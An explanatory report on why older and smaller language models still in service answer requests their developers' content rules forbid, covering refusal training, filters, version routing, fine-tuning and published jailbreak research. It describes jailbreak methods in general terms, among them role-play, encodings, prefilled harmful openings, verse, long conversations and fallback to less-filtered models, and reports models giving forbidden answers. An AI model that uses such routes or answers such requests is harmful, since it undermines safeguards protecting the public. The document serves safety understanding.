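# Why older language models still in use break their developers' content rules, and how independent tests show it

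## Content rules, refusal training and model versions

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) described wording meant to get forbidden answers from OpenAI's models. It failed in all 20 tries on GPT-5, the company's flagship model at the time, but worked 93% of the time on o4-mini, an older model that ChatGPT still offered.

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. The companies that build the best-known models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), publish rules about what their models may write, train each model to refuse requests that break those rules, and run further checks around it. They release new models often and do not always switch off the old ones. How well an old model follows the rules depends on which of these protections it has and when they were last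 changed.

### What the rules cover

Content rules are a developer's published statement of what its models must not produce. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, which first appeared in May 2024. One rule in the October 2025 text, "Don't provide information hazards", bars the model from giving "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property, including those involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2025) drew the line by level of detail, so the topic of a request alone does not determine whether the model may answer. For example, the model may describe methamphetamine in general terms, including its dangers and legal status, but may not give a recipe with quantities, temperatures or durations, even for a historical or educational purpose. It should say whether US law lists a certain virus as a controlled pathogen, but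 refuse to explain how to grow more of a dangerous one.

The rule has one notable exception, which lets the model translate or summarise restricted material that a user pastes in, provided it adds nothing dangerous. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the content. Otherwise, neither users nor businesses building on the model can switch the rule off. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five broad values in October 2026, but the blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red line" principles unchanged.

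Developers also publish usage policies, which are rules for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec covers how the model should behave, while the usage policies cover what customers may do with it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help building a weapon breaks the usage policies. If the model then supplies the instructions, it breaks the content rules, which is the failure refusal tests check for.

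OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to run up to three months ahead of its current models, and it acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully match the document. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported the same admission about the October 2026 version.

### How refusal training works

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text (trillions of word fragments, in the case of OpenAI's gpt-oss models). After this stage alone, it will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Developers then use refusal training to make the model decline requests that their content rules forbid.

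Refusal training begins with example conversations. People, or other models working from the rules, write requests and pair each one with the answer the developer wants. A request for a drug recipe gets a short refusal and perhaps an offer of safer information, while an ordinary chemistry question gets a full answer. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the desired answer more probable after that request. The harmless examples are as necessary as the harmful ones because a model trained only on refusals would soon refuse harmless requests too, such as questions about chemistry homework.

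Examples of this kind are slow to write, and they show good answers but not what makes other answers worse. So the developer has the model produce several answers to one request, and human raters, or a model standing in for them, choose between them. The developer uses many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score. A common formula puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. The main model then answers new requests, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its starting point, which helps preserve its other abilities.

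Newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can train that reasoning as well. OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to train its gpt-oss models to refuse requests (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The training examples in this method include reasoning that recalls the relevant part of a written policy and applies it to the request. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a grading model, given the policy text, judges to comply. The model learns to reproduce the parts of the policy it needs, so users' conversations do not have to contain the policy. OpenAI says such techniques help but are not a complete solution.

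Developers have also changed the kind of answer they train models to give. Earlier models learned either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, calls this approach brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent, and badly suited to subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe-completions, a training approach based on whether the output is safe rather than whether the request is allowed. A GPT-5 model can therefore follow the rules by giving a general answer instead of refusing.

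Whatever the method, the result is stored in the weights. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion of these numbers in a file of about 61 gibibytes, which contains no list of forbidden topics that an engineer could extend. Conversations with users do not change the weights. If the developer finds a weakness, it can train the model further, but that produces a new set of weights, and every copy of the old set still behaves as it did on the day of release.

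### What a model can say and what it will say

A model may fail to give a working recipe because its weights could not produce a correct one, or because refusal training has made the correct one an unlikely reply. The first model is usually called unable and the second unwilling, though "unwilling" here means only that the model is unlikely to give the answer when asked. Refusal training mainly changes that likelihood and leaves in place most of what the model learned from its training text.

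A developer has to intervene earlier to change what a model is able to say. Before training the gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered harmful material out of their training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. It then tested what the larger model could do, separately from what it would refuse to do. OpenAI retrained a private copy to perform as well as possible on dangerous biological and cyber tasks, as an attacker might, and measured its performance. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this copy did not reach the company's threshold for "High" capability. Testing the ordinary model's refusals could not have shown this, because a refusal doesn't show what the model would have written otherwise.

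The evidence on GPT-5 suggests the opposite. OpenAI announced a programme under which vetted life-science researchers would get a less restricted version of the model that gives detailed answers to questions the public version answers only in general terms. For those questions, at least, the model has the ability to answer in detail, and training suppresses it.

### The safeguards around a model

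A safeguard is anything that enforces the content rules, and refusal training is only one kind. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists others in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), including filtering users' instructions and using separate AI models to detect attacks. It adds that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse.

A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block them. GPT-5 launched with two biology filters that run in sequence. The first is fast and checks whether text concerns biology. If it does, the text goes to a slower reasoning model, which classifies it using a catalogue of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The two filters scan the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI said that they covered all traffic to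 gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, the two reasoning models in the GPT-5 family that it had trained on the same catalogue. A filter covers only the subjects and models that its operator assigns to it, so a product may have a filter that does not cover an older model in the same menu.

Filters are often language models themselves, and they make their own errors. OpenAI has released two, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, for other businesses to use. Fortune (2025) reported that security experts warned these could give companies a false sense of security.

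Developers back up their filters with monitoring and account suspension. OpenAI scans conversations with its GPT-5 reasoning models for signs of biological misuse, has specialists review the results, and bans users who seek help with such misuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows it to warn users, limit their use or terminate their access, and to block some outputs in real time. Monitoring and suspension can come too late to stop an answer. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, some users who asked about biological weapons and poisons received step-by-step guides, and OpenAI suspended the accounts involved.

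Developers can also edit the system prompt, an instruction they place before every conversation. In the spring of 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI withdrew the update and edited the system prompt of the model that stayed in service. The company notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect output less than training does.

The safeguards differ in whether the developer can improve them after releasing a model, and in whether they are included when someone downloads a copy.

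| Safeguard | Can the developer change it after release without retraining the model? | Does a downloaded copy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of the training text | No | Yes |
| Refusal training | No | Yes, until someone trains it away |
| System prompt | Yes | Only if the person running the copy writes one |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes | Only if the person running the copy adds them |
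| Monitoring and account suspension | Yes | No |

A developer can therefore improve the protection of an old model on its own servers years after release by extending new filters to it, although the model's trained refusals stay the same.

### One product, several versions

A version is one fixed set of trained weights, released under a name or a date. A product name can cover several versions. In the autumn of 2025, "GPT-5" in ChatGPT covered a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a smaller "mini" model of each kind. A router program chose between the fast and slow models based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and whether the user explicitly asked it to think hard. A single name can also refer to different weights at different times. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-5 document that its figures for live models such as o3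 come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

The default is what a user gets without choosing anything, which for ChatGPT at that time was GPT-5 with its router. Free users could send it 10 messages in five hours, and Plus subscribers could send 160 in three hours. After that, ChatGPT passed their questions to a mini version. With this automatic fallback, a user can start a conversation with one version and finish it with another that was trained differently.

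An older version is one that people can still use after the developer has replaced it as the default. OpenAI listed gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, but o4-mini remained available in ChatGPT, where some users preferred it. A small model is not necessarily an older version. The mini versions of GPT-5 were as new as GPT-5 itself, so age cannot explain a weakness in one of them.

OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b that August, two days before GPT-5. These are open-weight models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer has. OpenAI says that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

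A request can reach a model through the app, the automatic fallback, the developer interface (API) that other companies' software uses, or a downloaded copy. The route can affect which version handles the request and, even for the same version, which safeguards apply.

### Gaps, jailbreaks and independent tests

A gap is a request that a deployed model answers even though its developer's content rules forbid doing so. If the rules allow an answer, there is no gap, even if a tester finds the answer distasteful.

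Some gaps appear when a user asks a forbidden question directly and the model answers it. Others appear only with a jailbreak, which is wording or a conversation that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Common kinds include role-play, a gradual approach through harmless-looking steps, and automated rewording by a second model. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests. Retraining an open-weight model differs from jailbreaking it because retraining changes the weights and so creates a new version.

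Developers look for gaps in how their models follow content rules before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests and had a grading model check the answers against its policies. It also gave outside organisations special access to study other risks, such as deception. An independent test is one that people outside the company plan, run and grade, using a publicly available version. The result applies to the form of access they used. Testers who use the app are testing the weights together with the system prompt and any filters, and they often cannot tell which of these blocked a request. Testers who run a downloaded copy with nothing added are testing the weights alone.

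Outside testers may also need the developer's permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards, and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation. Anyone who runs such tests on either company's servers without permission risks losing their account.

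## Why refusal training leaves gaps

A model can refuse a question asked in plain English and then answer the same question asked in another form. Refusal training makes forbidden answers unlikely for requests that resemble the training examples, but people can phrase a request in far more ways than any set of examples covers.

### Two causes

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still start from: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

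Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse what the content rules forbid. These aims usually agree, but they can conflict. For example, a customer might ask a bookshop's chatbot, which is trained never to reveal how a novel ends, to summarize a plot in three sentences covering the beginning, middle and end. The chatbot can't follow that instruction without giving away the ending. If its training rewarded following instructions more heavily than withholding endings, it will probably reveal the ending. In this kind of jailbreak, an attacker adds ordinary-looking instructions to a forbidden request, choosing ones the model can't follow if it refuses.

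Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its refusal training does not cover. Suppose the same chatbot learned Welsh from its general training text, but every example of withholding an ending was in English. When a customer asks in Welsh, it may tell the whole story. Jailbreaks of this kind use rare languages, codes or odd formats that the model can read.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 forbidden requests based on the two companies' own safety testing. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The most effective jailbreak on each model combined several simpler ones, and it got answers to 94% of the requests on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. For every request, at least one jailbreak worked on each model. Role-play jailbreaks failed on Claude, which seemed to have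 been trained against harmful role-play, but that training did not stop other kinds. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one competing-objectives jailbreak, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers, which suggests that the jailbreak had worked because of its particular instructions.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that making models larger would fix neither competing objectives nor the gaps in what refusal training covers. The objectives compete because of what the training rewards, including the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, so the conflict exists at any size. Larger models also learn more languages and text encodings, which refusal training then has to cover.

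Neither company published its training data, so this evidence was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a leading hypothesis, and refines it by considering which areas of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for the second cause in newer training. It reports that jailbreaks a model resists one at a time can succeed when combined, because the combination is less like any of the refusal examples.

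### Refusals that depend on the opening words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that refusal training mostly changes how the model chooses the first few tokens of its response (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024).

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on a standard set of 330 harmful requests. It began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology. The base model, which is the same model before any refusal training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already finish a refusal, so training only had to teach it to start one. The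 researchers also compared the two models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Refusal training is brittle if it only makes the opening of a harmful answer less likely. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose training cuts the probability of the opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest at 0.9. The chance of a harmful answer drops from 45% to 0.09%, so the model will refuse almost everything in an ordinary test. But if a jailbreak gets the model past the opening, the chance of a harmful answer is 90%. The model can also get past it by luck, since models usually choose their words partly at random. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat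 went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens in place, it did so 57.0% of the time.

Refusal training mainly affects the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues pointed out one reason, which is that nobody naturally writes an example in which the answer starts to comply and then refuses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added a mathematical reason. Training changes the weights most where the model's predictions are uncertain or wrong. Even before refusal training, a model given the opening of a refusal predicts the rest well, so training on the later words changes it little. If the model gives the next word a probability above 1 − ε, the most that training on that word can shift the prediction, per unit of change in the weights, is proportional to √(2ε), which goes to zero as the probability approaches 1. The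 proof assumes probabilities near 1, but the measured ones were around 0.5, so it describes a tendency rather than the exact behaviour of real models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reached much the same explanation, that the training signal weakens as the answer goes on.

Lyu and colleagues later corrected the 2024 picture by showing that refusals can also fail after a safe opening. When a short stretch of harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-2-9b-it continued the harmful text more than 75% of the time. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found signs of harmfulness in a model's internal activity that grew clearer as a harmful answer went on, but the model's ordinary word choices did not reflect them.

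It is less clear how far this applies to today's commercial models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and settings, and that it does not establish that later training changes only the style of answers. Most direct measurements are on small open-weight models, because researchers need access to the weights to make them.

### Identically trained models with different gaps

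In October 2026, Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested whether the content of refusal training alone determines which prompts a model fails on (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*). If it did, two models with the same training would fail on the same prompts.

Chang and colleagues started from a public collection of models with 1 billion weights each. It covers 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the training text), with three runs of pretraining, the text-prediction stage, per recipe. The three runs use the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. The researchers gave all 75 models the same refusal training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They sent each one 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times per prompt, for about 9.6 million answers, and used another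 model to label the refusals.

They then compared how often the two models in each pair failed to refuse each prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates rose and fell exactly together, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The figures below are adjusted for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and refusal examples | 0.984 |
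| Data recipe and refusal examples, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Refusal examples only | 0.779 |
| Pretraining run only; different refusal examples | 0.558 |
| Data recipe only; different refusal examples | 0.470 |

Repeating the pretraining is enough to move the gaps. Changing the data as well moves them further, which held for all 25 recipes, but only a little. Chang and colleagues repeated one run on their own hardware with the same starting weights and the same order of text, and the resulting models still correlated at only 0.844 with each other and with the original. However, the data recipe accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often they failed overall.

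For the last two rows, the researchers replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of refusal training with the same number from other public sources. They had predicted that models from one pretraining run would still correlate above 0.811. The correlation was 0.558, so changing the safety data moved the gaps more than repeating the pretraining had. It also left fewer gaps, with the share of answers that were not refusals falling from 49% to 25%. Almost all of the drop in correlation came from one source of prompts, whose training examples were in the original safety data but not in the replacement. On a separate set of human-written jailbreaks, the correlation stayed at 0.821. This fits mismatched generalisation, and unlike with GPT-4 and Claude, the researchers knew exactly what the refusal training contained.

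Testers should therefore be careful about applying one version's results to another. A developer's new version may come from a new pretraining run, new safety data or both. If it refuses prompts that worked on the old version, it may still have other gaps that nobody has looked for. A good result for the new version is also little evidence about the old one. Even the most effective jailbreak may differ between versions. Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe.

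The most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked about 93% as often on a second model trained separately with the same recipe, as long as the refusal examples were also the same. Prompts that worked well in an old test are therefore a reasonable starting point for a new one, but they cannot replace it.

Commercial models are far larger than these, and nobody has repeated the experiment at their scale. The safety-data comparison used only three pretraining runs from one recipe and one replacement set. The labelling model missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate across the 150 models at 52.8%, which a human check lowered to 27.8%. The main finding still held when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, as models that shared a pretraining run agreed more closely than those that didn't.

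### Long conversations

The evidence so far concerns single prompts, but people talk to chatbots over many turns. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 conversations in which the user said they intended to treat themselves without a doctor. Unsafe answers rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later produced an unsafe one. First answers did not reliably predict later ones. One model gave fewer unsafe first answers than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that began with a safe answer later produced an unsafe one, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

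In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), researchers followed conversations for up to 101 turns. The share of safe answers kept dropping, falling to 15% for one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The researchers do not claim that the accumulating text is the only cause.

Spreading a request over several turns may not in itself make a jailbreak more effective. A tester with ten turns also has ten attempts, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a multi-turn method may look better simply because it tries more often. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages, which often worked as well or better. However, *MultiBreak* (2026) reports higher success with more turns, including for requests that models usually refuse in a single jailbreak message. Long texts can also make models refuse more or less often. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested models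 on long tasks and found that some refused much more after a certain amount of added text, perhaps because their training used mostly short examples.

### Small models and large ones

Small models are cheap to run, so they are often used as fallbacks or offered for download. Many of them are easy to jailbreak. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent twelve models 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreaks. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the jailbreaks succeeded 70.8% of the time on the model with 0.5 billion weights, 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. The success rate fell similarly in Meta's Llama models, from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion.

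Testing with plain requests revealed much less of the risk. They succeeded 11.8% of the time on the smallest Qwen model and 1.8% on the largest. Across all twelve models, the jailbreaks multiplied the odds of a forbidden answer (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) by between 5.7 and 18.1. The large models stayed safer under jailbreaks mainly because they gave fewer forbidden answers to plain requests in the first place.

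Pal's comparison has weaknesses. The small models ran locally in compressed form and the large ones ran on commercial servers, so size was not the only difference. The grading model was also least reliable on the small models, which produced many confused replies. Even after Pal removed every confused reply from the count, the small models other than Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini averaged about 40%, against 16% for the large ones. Chang and colleagues offer a better-controlled comparison, though only among tiny models. Their models shared the same data recipe and refusal training, and the share of jailbreak prompts that got past a refusal fell from 78% at 150 million weights to 70% at 300 million and 49% at 1 billion.

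Model size is a poor guide to robustness when training differs. In Pal's test, Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, broke its rules 25.4% of the time, while the much larger Mixtral-8x7B broke them 41.0% of the time. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to be more robust, but it tested only seven, so the trend could have been chance. In *JailBound* (2026), the mid-sized models were the most vulnerable in three families.

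A larger model is sometimes easier to mislead because it can follow instructions that a smaller one cannot. When Wei and colleagues encoded forbidden requests in 2023, GPT-4 decoded and answered 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies neither answered nor refused, mostly because it could not make sense of the input. Simple role-play, however, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4.

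More recent models show the same reversal. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused harmful requests written as verse more consistently than larger models in the same families. The researchers suggest that small models may not understand what the verse is asking for, but they did not test this. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that the smallest models in each family were the most robust when testers inserted a harmful question into their intermediate reasoning. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that larger models were more vulnerable to some automated attacks. The effect was weaker in OpenAI's models, which the researchers attribute to stronger safety training.

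Simple jailbreaks are more likely to work on small models, while large models are vulnerable to complicated jailbreaks that small models cannot follow. A test that uses only one kind of jailbreak will favour one size of model.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The most direct remedy for shallow refusals is to train the model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 256 such examples, mixed with harmless requests to preserve its other abilities. With five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty in place, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training helped less against an automated search for jailbreak wording, where the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests. The model's general usefulness declined slightly. In a standard comparison with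 an older model, graders preferred Llama-2's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

Lyu and colleagues found that this kind of training protects best against the type of failure used in the training. In their version of the experiment, the rate of harmful continuations was 3.8% to 20.9% when the harmful text came at the start of the answer, and 18.4% to 34.3% when it came partway through a refusal. Training on harmful text at random positions lowered the rate for mid-refusal text to between 2.7% and 5.9%, with little change in the rate for text at the start. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead changed the order in which the model sees its training examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, this training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did.

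Another remedy is to have the model reason about the policy before it answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) examines a model trained to write an assessment of the request first. The training's effect was spread across the assessment and was strongest near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first few words of a reply.

Reasoning models also did better in OpenAI's own tests. When the company put known jailbreaks around requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time, while gpt-5-main, which answers without long reasoning, did so 6.6% of the time. Among older models, the reasoning model o3 gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time and GPT-4o 6.3%. These models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Reasoning is also not enough by itself, since o4-mini, which failed so often in the NBC News test, is a reasoning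 model.

OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to give safe partial answers, called safe-completions, whereas its earlier model o3 had learned to refuse outright. OpenAI compared the two models and also ran controlled experiments. It reports that safe-completions made answers safer, especially on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the model more helpful.

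In realistic conversations of several turns, gpt-5-main did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with illicit activities, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and on sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. One reason the method did not help with threats may be that a request for a threat has no safe version to offer, whereas a chemistry question often has a useful general answer that leaves out the dangerous steps.

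## Why the gaps stay open in older versions

OpenAI trained safe-completions into GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. It kept offering o4-mini, whose weights dated from April and lacked the new training. Most improvements to refusal training reach users as part of a new version, so the gaps remain for people who stay on an older one.

People often describe this as safety "eroding", a word they use for three different things. Attackers can learn more about a version whose weights never change. Someone can alter a copy of a version by training it further or compressing it. Or a developer can release a successor that follows the rules less well, which is a fault in the successor and doesn't change the older version.

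### Fixed weights and growing knowledge

A new version has gaps from its first day, but few people know how to reach them until someone publishes jailbreaks that anyone can try. If each published jailbreak had an independent 2% chance of working on a given version, the probability that at least one of n jailbreaks works would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 18% after 10 jailbreaks and 64% after 50. Real jailbreaks are often variations on one another, so the actual probability would rise more slowly. But it can't fall unless the developer changes the weights or the safeguards around them.

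Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute tests models for several leading developers. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he said the team had broken one model with an attack that was already public, and that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. A method built to beat a new model's defences may also work on an older model that lacks them. That isn't guaranteed, since Chang and colleagues found that the most effective jailbreak often differs even between models trained with the same recipe.

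### The life of o4-mini

The version of o4-mini that OpenAI sold through its API is dated 16 April 2025. That June, OpenAI deployed an updated o4-mini meant to improve the length of its responses. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company withdrew the update within a week because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI can therefore change the weights behind a model's name quickly.

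o4-mini's successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, arrived on 7 August 2025 with safe-completions and the new biology filters. NBC News reported o4-mini's weakness in October 2025. OpenAI kept o4-mini in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026 and did not change the API at that point. On 22 April it told API customers that it would shut the model down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* still listed the April 2025 version for shutdown, so customers could go on using those weights for about a year after the NBC report.

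OpenAI may have tightened the filters around o4-mini during that year, but outsiders could not have told from the version's date. OpenAI's retirement policy allows a faster shutdown when safety concerns require one, but o4-mini got the usual six months' notice. OpenAI said it was retiring o4-mini and more than a dozen other models for reliability and to make it easier for developers to choose the right model.

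OpenAI and Anthropic both call models "legacy" when they no longer receive updates but still work. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* distinguishes these from deprecated models, which have a replacement and are due to be retired. A business can therefore build on a model that its developer has stopped improving but has not yet scheduled for shutdown. Neither company's definition specifies whether "updates" include changes to the filters.

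### Which versions get the new filters

Developers seem to decide whether to extend a new filter to an old version mainly by how dangerous they judge that version to be. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and each type of harm, based on what the model can do, according to *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for API customers. Filters also use computing power and block some harmless requests, so a developer has a reason to save the strictest ones for its most capable models.

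Anthropic first made this distinction in May 2025. Until then it had released every model under the same baseline protections, which included training to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to launch with a stronger set called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), including filters that check both requests and answers. Anthropic had considered this step for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but decided it was not required. Anthropic later said it had activated the stronger safeguards for "relevant models".

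The ASL-3 filters are also narrow. Anthropic designed them to block universal jailbreaks and extended help with building such weapons, and did not intend them to cover other subjects or single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. A new model with these filters may therefore be no better protected than an old one against requests for help with fraud, for example.

Some older models did not get the newer filters. When a filter stopped a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suggested continuing with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which "uses different safety measures and may be able to help". In 2026, the company's guide for API customers listed six recent models with filters that can decline a request, and said that another Claude model will usually answer a request they decline.

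Older versions do not always have weaker safeguards, though. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Claude Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, because it is not capable enough in biology to need more. Opus 5.5 is more capable and has stricter ones. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 must also have cybersecurity filters, because Anthropic has applied its programme for relaxing such filters for verified security professionals to both models, as well as to Opus 5.

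OpenAI's documents suggest a similar pattern. According to *Safety checks*, a guide for API customers, OpenAI added checks for hazardous information when it introduced GPT-5. The checks sort requests to GPT-5 by risk, and a business that repeatedly reaches the high-risk level can lose access to the model. In June 2026, OpenAI described the checks as classifiers "for GPT-5 and forward". The guide does not mention GPT-4o or o4-mini, so customers can't assume the checks cover those models.

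Even a new model may lack the strongest checks if it is small. In the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI runs extra biology and cybersecurity checks on the Sol and Terra models but not on Luna, which is faster and less capable. When a check holds up a request, the user may get the option to retry it with Luna. OpenAI says its usage policies and other safeguards still apply.

Developers can repair filters quickly when they decide to. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a better filter within about two weeks. It announced no change to the model itself. The new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but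 it also flags more harmless coding requests.

When Fable 5's filters block a request, it goes to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company considered this routine defensive work. It had set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. So an older model that answers a request its successor blocks does not necessarily have a gap, because the content rules may allow the answer.

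### Altered copies

Many businesses fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as a year of answered support emails. The developer's safety test results then no longer apply exactly to the new version. Even harmless examples can weaken refusals. Most of them show the model starting to help straight away, so the training may make it more likely to do the same with other requests, including ones it would have refused before.

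When refusals depend on the opening words, a small shift in the probability of those words can make harmful answers much more frequent. In the earlier example, refusal training had cut the probability of a harmful opening to 0.001, and the model gave a harmful answer 0.09% of the time. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 0.1, the model gives a harmful answer 9% of the time.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama-2.

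In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found that safety scores varied surprisingly widely after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. One business's test of its fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about another business's model, even if both started from the same version.

Fine-tuned copies can last as long as the version they came from. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models for 23 October 2026, three years after the first warning about them. The company is now closing its self-service fine-tuning and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, but existing fine-tuned models will keep working until it retires the versions they were built on.

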